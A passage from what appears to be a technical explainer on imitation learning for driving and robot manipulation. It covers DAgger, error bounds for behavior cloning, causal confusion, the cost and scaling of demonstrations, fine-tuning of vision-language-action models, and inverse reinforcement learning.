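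The new $e$ may also be larger than the old one, because a policy trained by DAgger has to fit both ordinary driving and a range of recoveries, and a small network may be unable to fit both.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human demonstrated the steering, and the learner chose its own steering by applying a linear formula to a shrunken image of the screen. With behavior cloning, recording more human laps didn't make the kart fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

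The cause was easier to see in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A cloned Mario that was right against an obstacle often stayed stuck there, because the training data had no examples of getting free. DAgger collected such examples once its own policies got stuck.

### What the labeling demands

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as judging whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what it should have been. A planning program can do this easily, but a person would find it tedious. Each lap in the kart experiment produced about 1,000 states, so 20 rounds required about 20,000 steering labels.

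Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people are also poor at this kind of labeling. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. In DAgger the learner is mostly in control, so the driver's steering usually has no effect, and the labels are worse as a result. Labeling constantly is also exhausting.

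SafeDAgger, an alternative to DAgger, trains a second network to predict when the policy's steering will differ too much from the expert's. The expert takes control at those moments, and only those states need labels. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger required far fewer labels than DAgger. The expert was a rule-based program, so the experiment couldn't show whether human labels improve with this method.

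Another problem on a real road is that a car has to reach dangerous states before anyone can label them. Methods that learn from human takeovers let the supervisor step in before the car reaches those states.

### Can cloning avoid the square?

For more than a decade, researchers commonly cited the $T^2e$ bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked whether the $T^2$ factor comes from cloning itself or from earlier analyses of it.

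The old analysis combined two bounds. With $n$ recorded drives, a right-or-wrong loss gives an error rate $e$ of order $1/n$, and the extra cost is then at most $T^2e$, or of order $T^2/n$. Neither bound can be improved on its own, but combining them can overestimate the extra cost. Suppose the policy gets every step wrong on 1% of the expert's drives and no steps wrong on the rest. Its error rate and its chance of making a mistake during a drive are both 1%. With $T = 100$, step 1 of the earlier argument would put that chance at up to 100%.

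Foster and colleagues therefore measured mistakes by the drive instead of by the step. They used the log loss, which suits this purpose because adding up the log probabilities of the expert's actions gives the log probability of the whole sequence. Minimizing it amounts to finding the policy most likely to have produced the recorded drives. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

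$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected return instead of cost, $R$ is the largest possible return for one drive, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the drive, $T$, doesn't appear in the bound, so if the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, the bound is the same for a short drive as for a long one. If every step can earn 1 point, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

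If we ignore constants and the logarithm, staying within one point of the expert over 100 steps takes about 10,000 demonstrations by the old analysis and 100 by the new one. For 200 steps, the figures are 40,000 and 200.

The result depends on three conditions:

- The learner's set of possible policies must include the expert's.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural network policies do. With separate parameters for each step, the square returns.
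- The expert must be consistent. If the expert acts partly at random, the learner has to estimate probabilities, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations again grows with $T^2$.

Human drivers probably violate the third condition, and small models often violate the first. A linear formula applied to a tiny image can't represent everything a person does in a kart race, which may be one reason extra laps didn't help there.

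Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on the new rate for every set of policies, even when recovery is easy. DAgger can still do better in particular cases, and they accept that it may have practical benefits that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, a cloned policy's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer, once they adjusted the reward for length.

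### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Steering is a problem for this theory because an angle can take any value. If the expert steers 12.30 degrees and the policy steers 12.31, the error is tiny, but the actions don't match. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth expert while almost never matching it exactly. The right-or-wrong error rate $e$ is then 1, so neither $T^2e$ nor the new bound is useful.

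Closeness is enough only if small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which they may not. Let $x_t$ be the machine's deviation from the expert's path and $u_t$ the policy's correction:

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t$$

The learner knows that $\rho$ is slightly more than 1 but not whether $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$. It can't find out from the recordings because the expert never leaves the path. If the policy corrects in proportion to the deviation, with $u_t = kx_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $k + \rho$ or $k - \rho$. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these has a size of at least $\rho$.

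If $\rho = 1.05$, an uncorrected deviation of 1 cm grows to 1.3 meters in 100 steps. With $k = -1.05$, the policy removes the deviation immediately if $\xi$ is $+1$, but if $\xi$ is $-1$, the deviation exceeds 16 meters after ten steps. Similarly, recordings of a trailer reversing in a perfectly straight line don't show which way to turn the wheel once the trailer drifts.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small copying errors can explode even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance, not only in an unstable one. They built two such systems, each with its own expert, and the two experts' recordings look identical. Each expert keeps its own system steady, but its corrections would destabilize the other. A smooth policy that fits the recordings must therefore destabilize at least one system. Doing nothing would keep both stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

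In simulations of a similar system, the policy's error on held-out recordings fell during training, but its error in operation rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy.

The size of the effect depends on the system:

- In stable systems, the error in operation can be about $1.05^T$ times the copying error, up to a cap. This applies to "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and add at most a fixed amount of noise.
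- In unstable systems, the factor can be $2^T$, and no method that learns from the expert's recordings alone can avoid it.

Both results apply to offline reinforcement learning, and to inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, because they hold however the learner uses the recordings. They imply that the number of demonstrations may have to grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the copying error falls in proportion to $1/n$, cancelling a factor of $1.05^T$ requires about 130 times as many demonstrations for 100 steps and about 17,000 times as many for 200. For an unstable system, 100 steps would require about $10^{30}$ times as many.

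The researchers constructed these examples as worst cases. Although the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, its errors didn't grow this way. But the proofs rule out a general guarantee that a practical number of ordinary demonstrations will be enough.

### Changing the policy or the data

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's own drives vary enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two practical remedies that don't need repeated rounds of labeling.

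One way to limit this growth is action chunking, which is already common in robotics. The policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before it looks at the state again. In a stable system, this gives a disturbance time to fade before the policy can react badly to it. Zhang and colleagues proved that fairly short chunks are enough to keep the total error from growing with the length of the task. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk, since predicting several actions and using only the first gives no such protection. On a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

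Chunking suits robot arms that receive target positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm toward each target. It may not suit a car that receives steering angles, because holding the wheel still doesn't return the car to the middle of the lane.

For systems that aren't stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions during some recordings. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the expert brings it back. The recording stores the expert's intended action, without the noise, so the policy learns the correction without copying the noise. Some recordings must stay free of noise, or the policy will learn a slightly shifted path.

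Adding noise worked about as well as DAgger's repeated labeling on one simulated robot. On another, DAgger could do worse because its poor early policies collected data from unhelpful states. Adding noise to a robot arm in a laboratory is fairly safe, but on a public road the disturbances would have to be small.

### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can therefore learn to brake when the light is on and mostly ignore the road. When that policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking.

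In causal confusion, a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. If a car's brake light comes on whenever the expert brakes, for example, the policy may learn to brake when it sees the light. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they show the same pattern. Extra information can make the problem worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the screens of Atari games, cloned policies played worse, even though they still had all the original information.

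A car's own motion can mislead a policy in the same way as the light, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and a policy makes ten decisions a second. The rule "stay stopped if already stopped" is right for 299 of the 300 decisions. It is wrong only when the light turns green, but a policy that follows it will never start moving again.

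Results on nuPlan fit this explanation. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Diffusion Planner, the imitation method that came close to CaRL in replayed traffic, lost nearly 10 points in closed-loop tests when it received more data about its own motion. The lower score doesn't prove that causal confusion was responsible. But the same kind of data helped the paper's own planner, which trains in simulation and earns reward for staying close to the recorded human path. A policy that relies on a misleading cue during this training soon leaves that path and loses reward.

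They also trained the same small network by plain behavior cloning, which allows a direct comparison:

| Training method, same network | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Practice in replayed traffic | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The gap reflects everything that closed-loop practice changes, so it doesn't show how much is due to compounding errors and how much to causal confusion. It also makes imitation from recordings look weaker than it is. Diffusion Planner, which has a larger network and trains on artificially disturbed versions of the data, also gets no closed-loop practice but does far better than this cloned network.

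## What happens when demonstrations are scarce or costly?

More recordings often help a cloned policy, but teams can be short of useful recordings in different ways. One team may have only an hour of merges. Another may have a thousand hours of driving in which no driver came close to a crash. A third may have plenty of merges, but by drivers who tailgate, which the car shouldn't copy. Collecting more of the same footage helps only the first team.

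### What a demonstration costs

A common way to record a robot demonstration is teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to move the robot through the task. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest drawback of teleoperation is probably its expense, because every recording ties up a robot and a person. The operator also often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate.

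Collecting demonstrations takes much longer than playing them back. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators worked four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations, so 64 person-hours produced 24 hours of data. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports only 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, because teleoperation required two people. Filming a person doing the task by hand yielded 45 minutes per person-hour.

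Estimates of what demonstrations cost vary widely. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates labor alone at about $290 per usable hour in North America, with a range of $190 to $520, and quotes a full-service price of $117 in China. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 per hour of active collection, the US federal minimum wage. Both papers compare human demonstrators with an automated way of producing demonstrations, so how soon automation pays off depends largely on the assumed wage.

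Equipment can cost less than demonstrations. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) gives \$2,000 as the lowest price for a capable two-armed setup. At \$290 an hour, seven hours of usable recordings would cost about as much.

Paying someone to drive an instrumented car would also be expensive. The CARLA and CarRacing experiments below avoided that cost by recording programs that drove in simulators, so they measure how much data a policy needs but not what it would cost to collect data from a human driver.

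### Covering more routes

Kieto, whose cloned CARLA policy drove for hours on empty roads, began with about seven minutes of manual driving. That was enough for a policy to follow the road, but about one drive in ten ended in a collision. Kieto later wrote a program to collect recordings more systematically:

1. It places the car at each starting point on the map and works out which turns the next junction allows.
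2. It shifts the car by up to 25 cm to the side and turns it by up to 3 degrees.
3. It lets the simulator's autopilot drive for 30 seconds.
4. It checks which way the car went and keeps the recording only if it still needs examples of that maneuver.

The check matters because the autopilot chooses its turns at random. The policy, a compact network with 1.36 million parameters, learned from 448 of these recordings, which total 3.3 hours and come from two small towns. It could also drive in a third town with wider, curving roads.

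Better coverage probably helped, but the data also grew nearly thirtyfold, and Kieto didn't score either policy on a fixed set of routes. The policy still had the lane's center line in the third town, which probably made the change easier.

Choosing routes for their turns didn't balance the training data. About 89% of the examples still showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching a junction or leaving it. Left turns made up about 12 minutes of the 3.3 hours of data, and braking about 4 minutes. Late in training, the error on turns was still more than twice the error on straight roads. The data contained no examples of stopping for traffic or red lights, because there was no traffic and the autopilot ignored red lights.

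### Turning disagreement into a penalty

If a team can't record more laps, it can let the policy practice and penalize it for entering situations that the recordings don't cover. Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (DRIL) detects these situations by comparing several cloned policies. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained five clones, each on a different random sample of the same recordings. The clones should agree in situations that the recordings cover, and they are likely to disagree elsewhere because they have no examples to imitate.

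Let $m_j(s)$ be the action that clone $j$ predicts in state $s$, with one number for steering and one for throttle or brake, and let $\bar m(s)$ be the average of the five. The disagreement about an action $a$ is

$$u(s,a) = a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a, \qquad \Sigma(s) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(m_j(s)-\bar m(s)\right)\left(m_j(s)-\bar m(s)\right)^\top$$

The policy receives +1 when $u$ is at or below a threshold and −1 when it is above. The threshold is the 98th percentile of $u$ on the expert's data, so about 2% of the expert's steps would receive −1.

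Suppose the policy steers at 0.5 with no throttle or brake. If the clones' steering predictions are 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, their variance is 0.00004 and $u$ is 0.00001. If the predictions are −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.23 and $u$ is about 0.06. Training alternates between PPO updates on this reward and ordinary cloning updates on the recordings.

The formula also has a loophole. Because it multiplies by the action, a car that does not steer, accelerate or brake always has $u = 0$ and earns +1, no matter how much the clones disagree.

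Petrazzini and Antonelo tested DRIL on CarRacing, a game in which the policy sees a track from above and scores points for covering it quickly. A score of 900 counts as solving the game. The demonstrations came from two trained programs. One often chose actions beyond the car's limits, which the game clipped, and the other always stayed within them. The table shows average scores over 100 tracks, with each policy sampling actions from its distribution.

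| Recordings | Best clone | Best DRIL policy during practice | Same DRIL run at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from the clipped expert | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20 from the clipped expert | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1 from the bounded expert | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20 from the bounded expert | 794 | 738 | 267 |

The results in the third column are too favorable to the method, because the researchers saved that policy when its true game score peaked. An engineer who used imitation because no reward was available wouldn't have that score. By the end of practice, three of the four runs had fallen below the best clone. The gain with one bounded recording also falls from 112% to 76% when compared with a clone that always took its average action, which scored 194. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

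Adding 19 recordings raised scores far more than using DRIL did. Plain cloning scored at least 758 with 20 recordings, while no policy trained on one recording scored above 350.

Clones can also choose the same wrong action. For some policies, the reward stayed near +1 even while the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so PPO had little to learn from but kept changing the policy. Performance still declined with a larger ensemble. DRIL did much better on the Atari game Breakout, where a clone trained on one recorded game scored 5 and DRIL scored 355.

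### More places or more repetitions?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied what to vary when recording more demonstrations. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which record a person's movements without a robot, and tested the resulting policies in over 15,000 trials on real robot arms. The main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

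Demonstrations in new places with new objects helped much more than additional demonstrations with the same ones. Performance in unfamiliar surroundings stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations with 8 combinations of place and object, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32. The researchers therefore recommend about 50 demonstrations per combination, with a different object in each place. They tested this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

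That afternoon's work relied on earlier data, because the policies used an image network pretrained on other pictures. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

The last few percent also take many demonstrations. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law, $1 - \text{score} = \beta X^{\alpha}$, where $X$ is the number of combinations and $\alpha$ is negative. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per combination, but this extrapolates far beyond 32 combinations. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that such exponents are loosely constrained, because each point rests on tens or hundreds of robot trials.

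Later work supports the preference for variety. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), training a simulated prosthetic hand in eight rooms instead of two raised its success rate in new rooms from 44% to 57%. Increasing the number of training objects from 75 to 100 did not change the success rate.

Some tasks need many more demonstrations than pouring does. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed increases linearly with $1/(P-c)$, where $P$ is the allowed error and $c$ is a constant for each task. If $c$ were zero and the line passed through the origin, halving the allowed error would increase the number needed from 100 to 10,000.

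More demonstrations may also not help when conditions change. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), success at normal speed rose from 27% with 50 demonstrations to 100% with 297. At double speed, where the expert still succeeded 84% of the time, the number of demonstrations made no clear difference.

### How many demonstrations does a pretrained robot need?

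Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers pretrain these models on recordings of many tasks, and users then fine-tune them on demonstrations of a new task, usually by behavior cloning.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) compared this approach with training from scratch. A real robot arm built from a few hundred dollars of parts had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The table compares π0.5, a pretrained model from the company Physical Intelligence, with ACT, a smaller policy that learned the task from scratch. Each figure comes from 40 attempts.

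| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% |

Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations but made no measurable difference with 100 or more. 100 demonstrations averaging 17 seconds each run for less than half an hour in total, so a team might just record more for a task this simple. Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so π0.5 may have leveled off because it needed longer training. The fine-tuning method mattered even more than the amount of data. When Cowling updated only a small set of added weights, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

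Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six pretrained models on simulated tasks. On one set of ten tasks, five of the six reached 97% to 99% success with all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, or about five per task, the same five ranged from 31% to 94%. On longer tasks, π0.5 reached 64% success with 25 demonstrations, while its predecessor π0 reached 50% with 100. The two have the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining. But NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 beat both of its successors on three of the four sets of tasks when data was limited. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from each run's best checkpoint.

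### The data behind a short demonstration

A few dozen demonstrations are enough only because the model has already been pretrained on a huge number of others. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the growth of pretraining data through π0 and later models, and two companies have since reported much larger datasets.

| Model | Recordings used in pretraining |
|---|---|
| RT-1 | 130,000 episodes |
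| OpenVLA | 970,000 episodes |
| π0 | About 10,000 hours |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours |

Collecting 10,000 hours of teleoperation would cost between \$1.2 million and \$2.9 million, at \$117 to \$290 an hour. Hand-held grippers and human video are cheaper because they need no robot, but half a million hours of footage would still take one person about 330 years of full-time work, at 45 minutes of footage per hour worked. Xiaomi (2026) also collected over 7,200 hours on real robots in people's homes for a second stage of training.

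Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1 model needed about one hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. According to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), the company compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. A demonstration that short can show the robot which task to do, but the robot must already know how to grasp.

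Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee success on a new task either. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on over a million recordings. After fine-tuning, it averaged 60.5% progress on 15 real tasks, well ahead of π0.5.

### Making up the missing recordings

Crashes are rare and too dangerous to stage, so researchers need another way to teach a policy to avoid them. In 2018, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo found that even 30 million examples of real driving weren't enough for plain cloning. For their system, ChauffeurNet, they altered recorded paths to make the car appear to have drifted off course, and trained the policy to return. Some altered paths led to collisions or off the road, so they added penalties that taught the policy to avoid both. Lu and colleagues later also used penalties, rather than copying alone, to make driving safer in rare, difficult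 scenarios.

Robot researchers now generate whole demonstrations. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilds a scanned scene in simulation, has a planning program perform the task there, and varies the results. SmolVLA, a small pretrained policy, reached 80% success with 1,000 generated demonstrations and 73% with 100 teleoperated ones. Each generated demonstration was therefore less useful, but it took only seconds of machine time. Because generation requires setup, it was faster than teleoperation only beyond 73 demonstrations on one task and 168 on another. The planner also has to be able to do the task, and it succeeded only 62% of the time on the harder task.

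### Getting more from the same clips

A better policy can also reduce the need for new recordings. In *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026) trained camera-based policies on the same 1,000 clips from Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. They started with a network that predicts a single action. If some drivers in the data brake for a hazard and others accelerate past it, this network may predict an action in between that makes the car coast.

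Their own policy generates ten possible actions and carries out the one closest, on average, to the other nine. If six of those actions are to accelerate and four are to brake, the policy will usually accelerate.

| Test | Single-action network | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| Emergency braking | 20% | 62% |
| Merging | 29% | 50% |
| Giving way | 30% | 50% |

Some of the gain comes from a better network design. Choosing among ten candidates instead of one accounts for 7.8 points of the driving score. The new policy still fails half the merges, and picking the most typical action won't help when most of the recorded drivers would have done the wrong thing.

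Predicting several actions at once, which protects robot arms from compounding errors, made this car drive worse. On the validation routes, the driving score fell from 82.9 with one predicted action to 73.8 with two and 45.2 with ten, even though the car carried out only the first action before predicting again. When it carried out several in a row, the score was close to zero. ACT, by contrast, carried out 100 actions at a time in Cowling's test, or more than three seconds of movement, but the ball in that test stayed still during that time, unlike traffic.

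### Recordings not worth copying

According to Potter, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. Some of the waste is easy to miss, such as the few seconds at the start of Cowling's demonstrations before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy, another method in the comparison, apparently learned from these frames to stay still at the start. The arm failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle seconds, it failed to start in only 15 of 150, and successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150. ACT and π0.5 always started even though they were trained on the untrimmed recordings, so the harm this flaw does depends on the policy.

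Deleting every imperfect recording may also remove the only demonstrations of an operator recovering from a mistake. For some recent models, developers instead keep failed attempts and label them. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, they train the policy with labels for how good each episode or action was, so that it can learn from a failure without imitating it. Those labels have to come from a person's judgment or a learned estimate.

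## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations, and when can it be trusted?

A cloned policy reproduces what drivers did but doesn't represent what they were trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward, which a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes. Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a freeway merge, where recordings from entry ramps could reveal a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed as the merge approaches. A car with a good estimate of those preferences could apply them on a ramp that nobody has recorded.

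### Which rewards fit an expert?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Their condition is simplest when the reward depends only on the state. Let $V(s)$ be the expert's expected return from state $s$. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the driver does next, so only the next state $s'$ matters. As Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

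$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_E(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

If a driver merges behind a truck, the inferred reward must give merging behind it at least as high an expected return as merging ahead of it. Each comparison like this rules out some rewards, but none rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because both returns are then zero. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that made the expert's action clearly better than the alternatives.

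### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for driving as good as the expert's, whether or not they found the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements that a designer picks, such as the time spent in each lane. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals for a drive $\tau$ and $w$ the unknown weights, so that the return is $w \cdot f(\tau)$. If $\bar f$ is the car's average and $\bar f_E$ is the expert's, then

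$$\left|\,w\cdot\bar f - w\cdot\bar f_E\,\right| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \bar f-\bar f_E\rVert$$

A car that matches the expert's averages therefore gets the same expected return as the expert, whatever the weights are. The same argument holds for matching the occupancy measure, but the car then has to match a frequency for every state-action pair instead of a few averages.

The method works like this:

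1. Average the features over the expert's recorded drives.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy trained so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy to maximize the reward with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until even the largest margin is close to zero.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the method takes a small number of rounds and then performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never find that reward.

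The method was tested in a simple highway simulator, with about two minutes of demonstrated driving for each of several styles. One style was to hit as many other cars as possible, and the learner reproduced that too, because the method cannot check whether the demonstrated behavior is desirable.

### The maximum-entropy model

Different behaviors can match the same averages. If experts change lanes once per drive on average, a car could do so once on every drive, or twice on half its drives and never on the rest. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over drives that has the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the averages.

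The derivation is short if every action has a certain outcome. The task is to choose $P(\tau)$ to maximize the entropy $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \bar f_E$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. With Lagrange multipliers $w$ and $\lambda$ for the two constraints, setting the derivative for each drive to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

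and therefore

$$P_w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(w\cdot f(\tau'))$$

The multipliers $w$ act as the reward weights. Drives with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies a drive's probability by $e$, or about 2.7.

To find the weights, the learner maximizes the average log probability of the demonstrations, which is $w\cdot\bar f_E - \log Z(w)$. The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the model's own feature average, so the gradient is

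$$\bar f_E - \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\,f(\tau)$$

If the experts change lanes less often than the model does, the update lowers the weight on lane changes. Learning stops when the experts' and the model's feature averages match. When a neural network replaces the weighted sum, the update compares time spent in each state instead of features. It raises the reward in states where the experts spend more time than the model and lowers it where they spend less.

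### An example with one lane change

Suppose that two drives to the exit are identical except that one includes a lane change. The only feature is the number of lane changes, so the model's probability of the lane change is $e^w/(1+e^w)$. If experts choose it 20% of the time, then $e^w = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and the weight is $\ln(0.25)$, or about −1.39. Following the gradient with a step size of 1 reaches this value gradually:

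| Update | Weight | Model's share of lane changes | Gradient (0.20 minus the model's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 43% | −0.23 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 37% | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 33% | −0.13 |
| End | −1.39 | 20% | 0 |

The weight becomes useful when it can be compared with others. Suppose the same drivers change lanes half the time when it saves ten seconds. The two drives then have equal returns, so saving ten seconds must be worth 1.39 points. The model can now predict a case that isn't in the recordings. If a lane change saves five seconds, its net reward is about −0.69, and drivers should choose it a third of the time.

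The weight is more reliable when it is estimated from more data. If the 20% comes from two drives out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share is about 3% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight between −3.7 and +0.2. With 200 drives out of 1,000, the interval for the weight is −1.54 to −1.23.

If none of the recorded drives includes a lane change, the best-fitting weight on lane changes is minus infinity. Crashes raise the same problem, because good drivers' recordings contain almost none. The recordings are evidence that a crash is bad, but they give little information about how bad. The size of the penalty then depends mostly on the limit the designer places on large weights. Drivers reveal something about the penalty when they accept or refuse a small risk, but only if the model includes the chance of a crash. Demonstrations are therefore a poor source for the crash penalty, which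 Knox and colleagues found to be the most badly wrong number in hand-written rewards.

The model also treats the 20% as chance. Perhaps there was a slow truck ahead on a fifth of the drives, and the drivers changed lanes on exactly those. If the features don't include the truck, a weight of −1.39 is wrong both with a truck ahead and without one. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists who study sequences of choices derived the same choice probabilities by assuming that people respond to things the researcher can't observe, which makes their choices look random from outside.

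A planner that maximizes the inferred reward will never change lanes here, although a fifth of the experts did. To reproduce that 20%, the planner would have to choose at random, using the model's probabilities.

### Why each update needs a planner

With only two drives, the model's average is easy to calculate. A car that picks one of five actions at each of 16 steps has more than 150 billion possible drives, and the gradient needs an average over all of them. The usual solution is to work backward from the end of the drive:

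$$Q(s,a) = r_w(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)$$

Computing $Q$ and $V$ is ordinary planning, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. Running the resulting policy forward gives the model's feature average. Each update to the weights changes $Q$ and $V$, so the learner has to plan again. If the environment is too complicated for exact planning, the learner has to train a policy by reinforcement learning instead, though not necessarily to convergence.

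These equations belong to a later version called maximum causal entropy, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes as the most popular formulation. The change matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a distribution over whole drives can give extra probability to drives where the other cars happened to make room, as if the driver had chosen that too. In the causal version, the driver chooses only actions, based only on what has happened so far.

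Some methods skip the planning. In *Density Matching Reward Learning*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) estimated how often the expert visits each state and action, then found the reward function of limited size that gives those visits the highest total reward. Without further smoothing, this reward is proportional to the visit frequency. It is quick to compute, but it treats whatever the expert does often as good, so a driver who spends a long time at red lights would produce a high reward for standing at red lights.

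### Learning how people choose routes

Route choice is a good fit for inverse reinforcement learning because the map already describes the environment and the outcome of a turn at a junction is certain. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, also from 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues learned the preferences of 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving.

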